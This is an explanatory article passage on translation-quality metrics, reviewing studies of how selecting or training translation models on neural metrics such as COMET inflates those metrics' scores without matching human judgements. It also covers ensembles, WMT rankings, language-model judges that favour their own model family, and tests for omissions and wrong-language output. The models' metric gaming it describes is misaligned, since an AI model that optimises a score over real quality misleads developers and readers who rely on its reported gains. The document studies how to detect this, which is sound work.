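Both metrics scored the wrong translation lower than the right one: KIWI-XXL gave them 0.70 and 0.83, and COMET-22 gave them 0.68 and 0.74. But COMET-22 also gave 0.68 to another candidate, in which the rater found no errors. A low score on a second metric can therefore result from a translation's wording and doesn't necessarily mean that the metric detected a mistake.

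Kovacs and colleagues suspect that choosing translations with a single metric often trades accuracy for fluency in this way. In the Chinese user reviews, choosing with MetricX cut the fluency penalty from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy penalty from 1.23 to 2.36. MBR decoding may not use the source at all, so a fluent mistake that appears in many of the 128 samples can be chosen. That can't be the whole explanation, because KIWI-XXL does use the source and the translations chosen with it were no better. On German news, they had more errors of both kinds.

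These results contradict earlier studies in which people preferred MBR output. Kovacs and colleagues think that the older gains came largely from fluency and style, and that newer models leave less room for them. Gemini's ordinary output scored better overall on MQM than the professional reference in all six directions. This fits the calculation above, in which the real gain shrinks as the candidates become more alike in quality.

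A different single metric would probably not have helped much. Kovacs and colleagues compared each metric's scores for the rated translations with the MQM scores, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For the neural metrics in general use, tau ranged from about 0.03 to 0.34, depending on the metric and translation direction. Some metric had already selected most of the rated translations, so these figures are only a rough guide to the other candidates.

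### Why an ensemble worked better

People preferred translations chosen by several metrics together. The most successful ensemble ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank, so an error in one metric is not enough by itself to get a translation chosen. For example, a candidate ranked first by MetricX but 99th by COMET-22 has an average rank of 50 and loses to one ranked 20th by both.

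This ensemble combined ten general-purpose metrics, including MetricX, COMET-22, BLEURT, a smaller CometKiwi and four lexical metrics, with specialised metrics for the African and Indian languages. Across the six directions, its translations had the lowest MQM penalty of any system tested, significantly lower than the ordinary output. It came first in every direction except English into Hindi.

The calculation suggests why it helped and what it left unsolved. If ten metrics each have a bias variance of 1 and every pair has a covariance of 0.5, the variance of their average bias is

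1/10 + (9/10) × 0.5 = 0.55

The real gain per point then rises from 0.5 to 1/1.55, or about 0.65. If the metrics' biases were unrelated, it would reach 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Averaging removes most of the error specific to one metric but none of the error common to all ten.

KIWI-XXL and xCOMET were not in the ensemble, so they can serve as second metrics for it. The translations chosen by the ensemble scored 85.2 on xCOMET and 79.5 on KIWI-XXL, and those chosen by MetricX scored 85.5 and 79.0. People saw a clear improvement over the ordinary output with the ensemble but generally none with MetricX. Both outside metrics correctly showed the ensemble's improvement, but they also showed one of about the same size for MetricX.

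COMET-22 and BLEURT scored the ensemble's choices well above MetricX's, in line with the raters. But both metrics were used to make those choices, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

### Distortions in single sentences

Averages like these can hide where the scores go wrong. Pombal and colleagues looked at single sentences in experiments with Tower-v2, a translation model from Unbabel, the company behind COMET. The 7-billion-parameter version wrote 20 candidates for each sentence in four WMT'23 directions, and MBR decoding picked one using COMET-22, BLEURT or a lexical metric. These are the averages for English into Chinese with the two neural metrics:

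| Chosen by | COMET-22 | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (ordinary output) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| COMET-22 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 |

A developer who chose translations with COMET-22 and checked them with BLEURT would have concluded that they had got worse. Checking with any of the other three metrics would have suggested that they had improved. The same happens in reverse when BLEURT is used to choose. In the other three translation directions, all the neural metrics rose whichever of the two was used. Pombal and colleagues got similar results with 50 candidates and with the 70-billion-parameter Tower, but nobody rated these translations, so it isn't known which metrics were right.

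They then compared two ways of improving on the smaller Tower's ordinary output, using the larger Tower, which involves no metric at output time, and using MBR decoding with COMET-22. For each sentence, they plotted the change in COMET-22 against the change in chrF. With the larger model, the two scores moved in the same direction for over 70% of sentences. With MBR decoding, this fell to around 63%, and in about a third of sentences COMET-22 rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF did not change, COMET-22 rose by almost two points on average. In ordinary comparisons, a lead of that size would mean people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time.

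MBR decoding with BLEURT distorted COMET-22 in the same way, though less strongly. COMET-22 was not used to choose those translations, so the distortion looks like the result of a bias the two metrics share. A rise in COMET-22 without more word overlap could also reflect better translations that use different words, and Pombal and colleagues accept that lexical metrics may underrate these.

For that reason they repeated the comparison with human scores from WMT24, the 2024 competition, again for English into Chinese. They compared GPT-4, the system that people had rated best, with the larger Tower, which used COMET for MBR decoding. They measured each system's lead over four others that had not used COMET. The distortion was still present, as Tower's lead on COMET was larger than GPT-4's for a given lead in human scores.

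The correlation between two metrics on ordinary translations is a poor guide to how one will change when the other is used to select translations. On this test set, COMET-22 correlated almost equally with MetricX (0.69) and chrF (0.67), but selecting translations with COMET-22 improved MetricX scores and lowered chrF from 43.23 to 39.75.

### Tower at WMT24

WMT24 applied the standard advice on a large scale. Its organisers ranked systems automatically before the human evaluation, using MetricX and a large CometKiwi. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that they chose two metrics built on different underlying networks to limit bias.

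Tower came first in this ranking in all 11 language pairs, usually by a wide margin. In the human evaluation, it was in the top group of machine systems for eight of the pairs. It had the highest average human score of any machine system only for English into Czech, and tied with GPT-4 for English into Chinese. Four other machine systems had higher human scores for English into Spanish, and five did for English into Japanese.

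Kocmi and colleagues attribute the difference to the use of the same metric, COMET, in both the system and the ranking. This is slightly imprecise, because the ranking used CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, together with MetricX, from a rival laboratory. That makes the result more worrying, because both metrics overrated Tower's output relative to its competitors' even though neither was used to select it.

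Still, Tower was an excellent system, and its lead was real, though the metrics overstated it. The organisers also had no version of Tower without MBR decoding to compare it with. Some of the error may therefore have occurred without MBR decoding, perhaps because the metrics score Tower's style too highly however its output is chosen.

Pombal and colleagues used these human scores to test whether switching metrics would have given a more accurate ranking. Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy, compares how sure a metric and the human raters are that one system is better than another. For each pair of systems it is

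1 − |pₕ − pₘ|

where pₕ and pₘ are the p-values from a statistical test on the human scores and on the metric's scores. A metric gets 1 if it is as sure as the raters about the same winner. It gets 0.5 if it leaves no doubt while the human scores are evenly balanced, and 0 if it is certain of the wrong winner and the human evidence is just as strong.

Over all pairs of systems that included Tower, COMET scored 0.828, MetricX 0.822 and xCOMET 0.820. When Tower was compared only with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the scores fell to 0.678 for COMET, 0.652 for MetricX and 0.648 for xCOMET. Switching from COMET to another metric brought no improvement, even though Tower's output had been chosen using COMET, which ought to have made COMET the least reliable of the three.

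COMET's small lead comes almost entirely from Czech into Ukrainian, where COMET scored 0.67, MetricX 0.38 and xCOMET 0.34. Without that pair, the averages are 0.679 for COMET, 0.680 for MetricX and 0.678 for xCOMET, so the lead isn't a sign that COMET was better.

In eight of the 11 language pairs, COMET, MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi had exactly the same accuracy to four decimal places. This is probably because all four separated Tower from its strong rivals with practically no statistical doubt, so only the human scores affected the result. Each metric's accuracy was 0.30 for English into Japanese and about 0.21 for Japanese into Chinese, because the human scores pointed against the ranking that all four gave. In those two pairs, a developer who checked COMET against the other three metrics would have got the same wrong answer from each.

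On single segments the order changed slightly, with xCOMET at 0.451, COMET at 0.446 and MetricX at 0.439 against the strong rivals. (These figures can fall below 0.5 without being worse than guessing, because when human raters score two translations equally, a metric is counted as correct only if it also gives them identical scores.) xCOMET was therefore a better choice than COMET at this level, but only by half a percentage point.

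### How far this carries over to CPO

Neither study settles whether preference training has the same problem. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback might resist it better, since they don't use the evaluation metric directly. They add that similar problems may still occur, partly because preference data resembles the data that metrics learn from. Pombal and colleagues leave preference training to future work and say that the human ratings needed to study it are lacking.

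The reason for optimism is weaker for CPO, because Kovacs and colleagues were discussing training on human preferences, and CPO's preferences usually come from a metric.

CPO compares few candidates and mostly passes the metric's consistent errors on to the model. This should make the bias smaller, but may not make it easier to detect. A second metric is unlikely to repeat a chance error in the first, but if human annotators overlooked a habit in the translations they rated, every metric trained on those ratings could share the resulting error.

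A second metric can catch some habits but not others. For example, *Penalizing Length* found that, in translation into English, the bias towards shorter text was much stronger in CometKiwi than in MetricX. If CPO learned brevity from CometKiwi's labels, this would do little to raise its MetricX score, and the difference between the two metrics might expose the problem. The same check would fail for a habit that raises both scores, like the fluent mistake about stock.

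The scores that Kovacs and colleagues report offer some reassurance about the original CPO model. Choosing translations with KIWI-XXL or xCOMET left COMET-22 level or slightly lower and reduced BLEURT, and people did not prefer the chosen translations. CPO trained on labels from the same two metrics, but it raised COMET-22, and it raised BLEURT by about a point, so its gains don't follow that pattern. One plausible reason is that ALMA was weaker than Gemini and had more to learn, especially from pairs in which GPT-4 supplied the better translation. The comparison is loose, since the models, languages and procedures all differ.

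A case from the following year suggests that training alone can produce the same gap between metric scores and human judgements. In their findings for WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues report that Shy-hunyuan-MT, which used preference pairs and reinforcement learning but no reranking, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair but did considerably worse than the top systems with human judges. The organisers had by then added more metrics to the ranking, but these were not fully independent of the systems, because xCOMET had been part of Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward and some teams had trained on one of the language-model graders.

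For a developer using CPO, a rise on a second neural metric is therefore weak evidence of better translation. If the two metrics' biases are correlated, gaming the first should also raise the second. A fall is stronger evidence that something has gone wrong, but it isn't proof, as the disagreement between COMET-22 and BLEURT on Chinese shows.

The success of the ensemble also suggests labelling CPO's pairs with a broad group of metrics. The original recipe averaged only two, which are too closely related for much of their error to cancel. Neither Kovacs and colleagues nor Pombal and colleagues tried a wider ensemble for preference labels. However, each metric used to label the pairs leaves one fewer to check the result.

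## Do other checks work better than a second neural metric?

Neural metrics are unreliable checks on each other because they are trained on the same human ratings. BLEU and chrF are not trained on ratings, so they can't learn to miss errors that annotators overlooked.

### Word overlap as a warning

Lexical metrics are poor at ranking strong systems. Pombal and colleagues tested how well metrics ranked Tower, which had used COMET to choose its output, against three strong rivals at WMT24. COMET had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.678, compared with 0.456 for chrF. A developer who switched from COMET to chrF because of the interference would have ranked these systems less accurately.

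Pombal and colleagues suggest that lexical metrics may be biased against output chosen with a neural metric. The earlier calculation for two metrics shows how this could happen. Suppose the candidates differ little in quality (a variance of 0.1) and each metric's bias has a variance of 1. Suppose also that the neural metric tends to overrate free paraphrases, which the lexical metric underrates, so their biases have a covariance of −0.5. Each one-point gain on the neural metric then brings

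real gain = 0.1/1.1 = 0.09

change in the lexical metric = (0.1 − 0.5)/1.1 = −0.36

The translations have improved slightly, but the lexical score has fallen. The lower score is a reason to look at the reworded translations, but it doesn't show that they are worse. CPO often lowers word overlap even when no metric labelled the preference pairs.

Lexical metrics take very little compute, but they need a good human reference. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports how human references ranked when WMT's annotators judged them alongside machine translations under MQM. A reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year, the Japanese-to-Chinese reference came second, the English-to-Spanish one eighth, and the two English-to-German ones sixth and ninth. If a model already translates better than the reference, matching more of the reference's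 words does not necessarily improve its translation.

References are also becoming scarcer and less independent of machine translation. For its 2026 competition, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to produce references by editing machine output, and planned to have no human reference for many language pairs. An edited reference probably keeps much of the machine's wording, which would favour systems that produce similar wording.

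Lexical metrics do much better when a translation fails outright. Kim and colleagues kept a machine translation fixed and replaced its reference with a translation into an unrelated language. chrF fell by 40 points on average. MetricX worsened by only 0.78 on its 25-point scale, compared with 7.11 when the replacement was a neighbouring sentence in the right language. Multilingual networks represent sentences with the same meaning similarly across languages, whereas chrF relies on matching characters. The test damaged the reference instead of the translation, but its results are consistent with the cases in which neural metrics gave high scores to output in the wrong language.

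The evidence from WMT25 is less clear. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* used only chrF++ for English into Bhojpuri, because nobody knew whether the other metrics were reliable for that language pair. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which led the automatic ranking for almost every other pair, came 21st of 35. CommandA-WMT scored 31.8, below the original Command A's 34.4. Training on neural metrics may have inflated these systems' scores on other pairs, or the systems may simply have been weak in Bhojpuri.

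### Language models as judges

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that grades translations according to written instructions. The instructions can name the target language, and WMT's organisers hoped this would stop a judge from rewarding fluent text in the wrong language.

Using a language model as a judge helped only partly in Egyptian Arabic, where human raters gave CommandA-WMT less than half the score they gave the original Command A. GPT-4.1 scored CommandA-WMT only 4.6 points below the original, and Command A scored it two points above. CommandA-WMT was built from Command A, and Pombal and colleagues cite several studies in which language models favoured output from their own family.

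A model-based judge can interfere with an evaluation in the same way a metric can. Pombal and colleagues repeated their MBR experiment on Chinese-to-English translation with the smaller Tower model, choosing among the candidates with COMET or one of two judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore. The table shows how much each score changed from its value for Tower's ordinary output, and a rise is an improvement in every column.

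| Chosen by | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | −0.93 | +0.74 | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| Prometheus 2 | −2.81 | −0.80 | +0.52 | +0.08 |
| InstructScore | −2.56 | −0.58 | +0.12 | +1.21 |

Each judge's score rose most when that judge chose the translations. The other judge's score rose slightly, while chrF and COMET fell. When COMET chose, both judges' scores rose, so a developer who used a judge to check COMET's choices would have seen an improvement. Nobody rated these translations, so the improvement may have been real. Today's best models might be harder to game than these two judges, but the experiment doesn't test that.

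Developers have already started to choose their output with stronger judges. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to refine its translation repeatedly, producing a series of candidates. Language models then compared the candidates in pairs, and the one with the most votes became the output. In tests on WMT25 data, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately. But evaluating such a system with a similar judge raises the same problem as with COMET and MBR decoding.

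### What readers liked and the metrics did not

Ratings from judges and metrics can also differ from readers' when no metric has shaped the translation. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) compared the published English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with new ones by a team of AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Two readers per novel read about 8,000 words of each version without knowing which was which, then compared the versions side by side in passages of about 300 words.

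After reading the full excerpts, readers preferred the human version in 19 of 30 cases, which could be chance. In the passage-by-passage comparison, their preference for the human version was statistically significant, but all three automatic measures favoured the machine version.

| Measure | Human translation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that readers preferred | 522 | 250 |
| CometKiwi (higher is better) | 0.722 | 0.760 |
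| MetricX without references (lower is better) | 5.67 | 5.18 |
| LiTransProQA (higher is better) | 0.920 | 0.996 |

LiTransProQA is a judge for literary translation, run here on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its near-perfect score for the machine versions is probably partly due to interference, because the agents had used a modified LiTransProQA to review and revise their drafts. Interference can't explain the CometKiwi and MetricX scores, because the agents used neither metric. CometKiwi also had the strongest negative correlation with readers' choices, at −0.32.

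The readers compared two English texts, so their choices show which version read better, not how faithful it was. They almost always believed the version they preferred was the human one, but they correctly identified the machine version in only 17 of 30 cases, so a bias towards human work can hardly explain their choices. Preferences also varied between books, and in one novel readers chose the machine version for 88% of passages. The result was more lopsided in a follow-up on translation into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese, where five readers preferred the human version in 103 of 111 comparisons.

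These findings matter for CPO because the original recipe uses a CometKiwi model and xCOMET to rank human translations against machine ones. Labelling pairs from these novels with CometKiwi would often have trained a model to avoid the version that readers liked better. The original training sentences were not literary, though, and the metrics may score them differently.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic evaluator that gave edited machine translations an average rank of 1.3 and human translations written from scratch an average rank of 13.3. Editing may produce better translations, or the evaluator may favour text that began as machine output. The paper leaves that question to human judges.

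### Correcting the inflated score

Pombal and colleagues also tried to repair the inflated score. Their method, MintAdjust, estimates what score a translation would have received from the interfering metric without the interference. In their main test, the interfering metric was COMET, and they proceeded as follows:

1. They took Tower's ordinary translations, which COMET had not helped to choose.
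2. They scored each translation with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
3. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four.
4. They scored the competing systems' translations, including Tower's MBR output, with the same four metrics and used the forest's predictions in place of the COMET scores.

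For example, suppose that ordinary translations with a given set of scores on the other four metrics average 87 on COMET, and that MBR decoding produces a translation with the same four scores but a COMET score of 89. MintAdjust would give it about 87 and treat the other two points as inflation.

The method needs no human ratings, but it can't remove a bias that the other metrics share. With only one other metric and a linear prediction, the corrected score would rank systems exactly as that metric does, so any benefit has to come from combining several metrics whose biases differ. The table gives the soft pairwise accuracy of each option on pairs of systems that include Tower.

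| Score | Against three strong rivals | Against all systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.456 | 0.596 |
| xCOMET | 0.648 | 0.820 |
| MetricX | 0.652 | 0.822 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.678 | 0.828 |
| MintAdjust | 0.685 | 0.828 |

The gain over uncorrected COMET is 0.007 against the strong rivals and practically zero overall. Pombal and colleagues also varied which metrics the forest used and which systems it learned from. The best version used only reference-based metrics, learned from all the other systems, and scored 0.866 overall. Some of its advantage may be luck, because it was the best of 18 versions on the same test data. Versions that used only reference-free metrics scored 0.820, slightly below uncorrected COMET.

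Pombal and colleagues tested MintAdjust only on MBR output, not on a model trained with CPO. A developer could adapt it to CPO by training the forest on the model's translations from before CPO and applying it to those from afterwards. But CPO can also change a model's wording for reasons unrelated to the metric. If legitimate rewording lowered chrF, the forest might predict too low a score and hide a real improvement.

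### Tests for particular errors

A developer who suspects a particular fault can test for it directly. Before training, they can add the fault to good translations and check that the labelling metric lowers their scores. After training, they can count how often the fault appears in the model's output.

*AskQE* (2025) tested the metrics themselves by making minor or critical changes to translations and scoring the results with the reference-free versions of xCOMET (higher is better) and MetricX (lower is better).

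| Change to the translation | xCOMET, en→es | MetricX, en→es | xCOMET, en→fr | MetricX, en→fr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym (minor) | 0.882 | 3.33 | 0.845 | 3.68 |
| Harmful addition (critical) | 0.885 | 2.52 | 0.842 | 2.90 |
| Omission (critical) | 0.870 | 3.46 | 0.830 | 3.73 |
| Changed meaning (critical) | 0.712 | 6.51 | 0.573 | 6.72 |

Both metrics penalised a changed meaning heavily but scored omissions almost the same as synonyms. MetricX gave harmful additions a smaller penalty than synonyms. Some of the synonyms may have been poor substitutes, but a metric with these scores could easily rank a translation with invented content above one with an unusual word. xCOMET separated omissions from synonyms better in Hindi, scoring them 0.517 and 0.611 respectively, so a developer needs to run the test in the language concerned.

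Other tests have found different weaknesses. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) reports that every metric it tried could tell a proper translation from an unrelated or scrambled one. But the metrics were poor at detecting wrong tenses, wrong titles and modern meanings given to ancient words, and none was reliable on every type of error. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) compared metrics with human ratings and found that the metrics overrated sentences in which one mistranslated key word changed the whole meaning. They also tended to favour literal translation. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) tests how metrics handle empty output and text in a wrong or mixed language.

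Kim and colleagues report that names are a weakness of every metric they tested. When they replaced a name in the reference with a wrong one, xCOMET's score for an unchanged translation rose in 27% of cases and MetricX's improved in 23%. This result needs caution because the altered references may have differed from the originals in other ways. The chrF score rose in 98% of cases, by an average of 43 points, although a wrong name should normally reduce the reference's overlap with a translation.

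WMT has run a subtask in which participants build test sets to expose metrics' failures. Omissions are especially hard for metrics that mark errors to handle, because there are no words to highlight. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists an audit by Maksim Silchenko, with a preregistered analysis plan, of whether metrics treat omissions and additions differently. In CPO, a metric that penalises omissions too lightly will tend to label incomplete translations as chosen.

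Tests on the trained model's output can take very little compute. A language-identification program, like the one in WALAR's reward, can find output in the wrong language. A length check compares the translations from before and after training. If the change in length varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 15%, the average over 2,000 sentences has a standard error of about 0.3%, so even a 1% shift towards shorter text would be detectable. The check can't show whether the model has become more concise or has started to leave things out. Such tests also can't find a fault that nobody thought to look for, such as an overused phrase that readers dislike.

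### Asking people

People can notice faults that nobody anticipated, but their time is expensive, so in 2025 WMT used automatic metrics to choose which systems they would evaluate. It received entries from a record 36 teams and chose about 18 systems per language pair. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* explains that the organisers took the eight best-ranked systems from the track for smaller open models, then filled the remaining places with the best-ranked of the rest. For every other system, the automatic ranking was final. An overrated system could therefore take the place of a better one, and the human evaluation couldn't reveal the mistake because nobody rated the excluded system.

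The WMT organisers gave other reasons to distrust the metrics. Researchers have mostly tested the metrics' reliability on sentences, but WMT used them on paragraphs. In the speech section, the metrics relied on automatic transcripts, so a system could lose points for translating the speech correctly where the transcript was wrong.

In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi (2026) promised human evaluation for every entry, with no preselection by automatic metrics. WMT planned to use dynamic sampling to spread annotators' effort over all the systems, and to have annotators compare several translations of the same text. It could still drop broken systems and, if there were far too many entries, the worst systems outside the open-model track. Machine Translate's programme gives the resulting findings paper the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

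WMT listed 23 language pairs for the competition, so human rating would take a long time. Zouhar and colleagues measured 54 seconds per translation when annotators saw three at once. At that rate, 100,000 ratings would take about 1,500 hours.

A developer comparing one model before and after CPO needs far less. If readers truly prefer the new model in 60% of the comparisons that aren't ties, about 200 such comparisons give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the true figure is 55%, it takes about 780. Ferstler and colleagues paid about $4,000 for 772 passage comparisons, which also covered reading the full excerpts.

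The result also depends on what the developer asks people to do. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared several methods of human evaluation and found that they ranked systems inconsistently. It also reports that machine translations now surpass human references in accuracy, whereas Ferstler and colleagues' readers preferred how human translations read. Even on the same task, two of those readers chose the same version of a passage only 64% of the time. For a model trained on a metric's preferences, at least some of the raters should see the source, because without it a fluent mistake can look correct.

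Automatic checks can help a developer choose which translations to show human raters. Translations whose labelling metric score rose sharply while chrF fell are a good place to look for gaming, and so are those that became much shorter. But these translations are not typical, so measuring the model's overall improvement still requires human ratings of a random sample.
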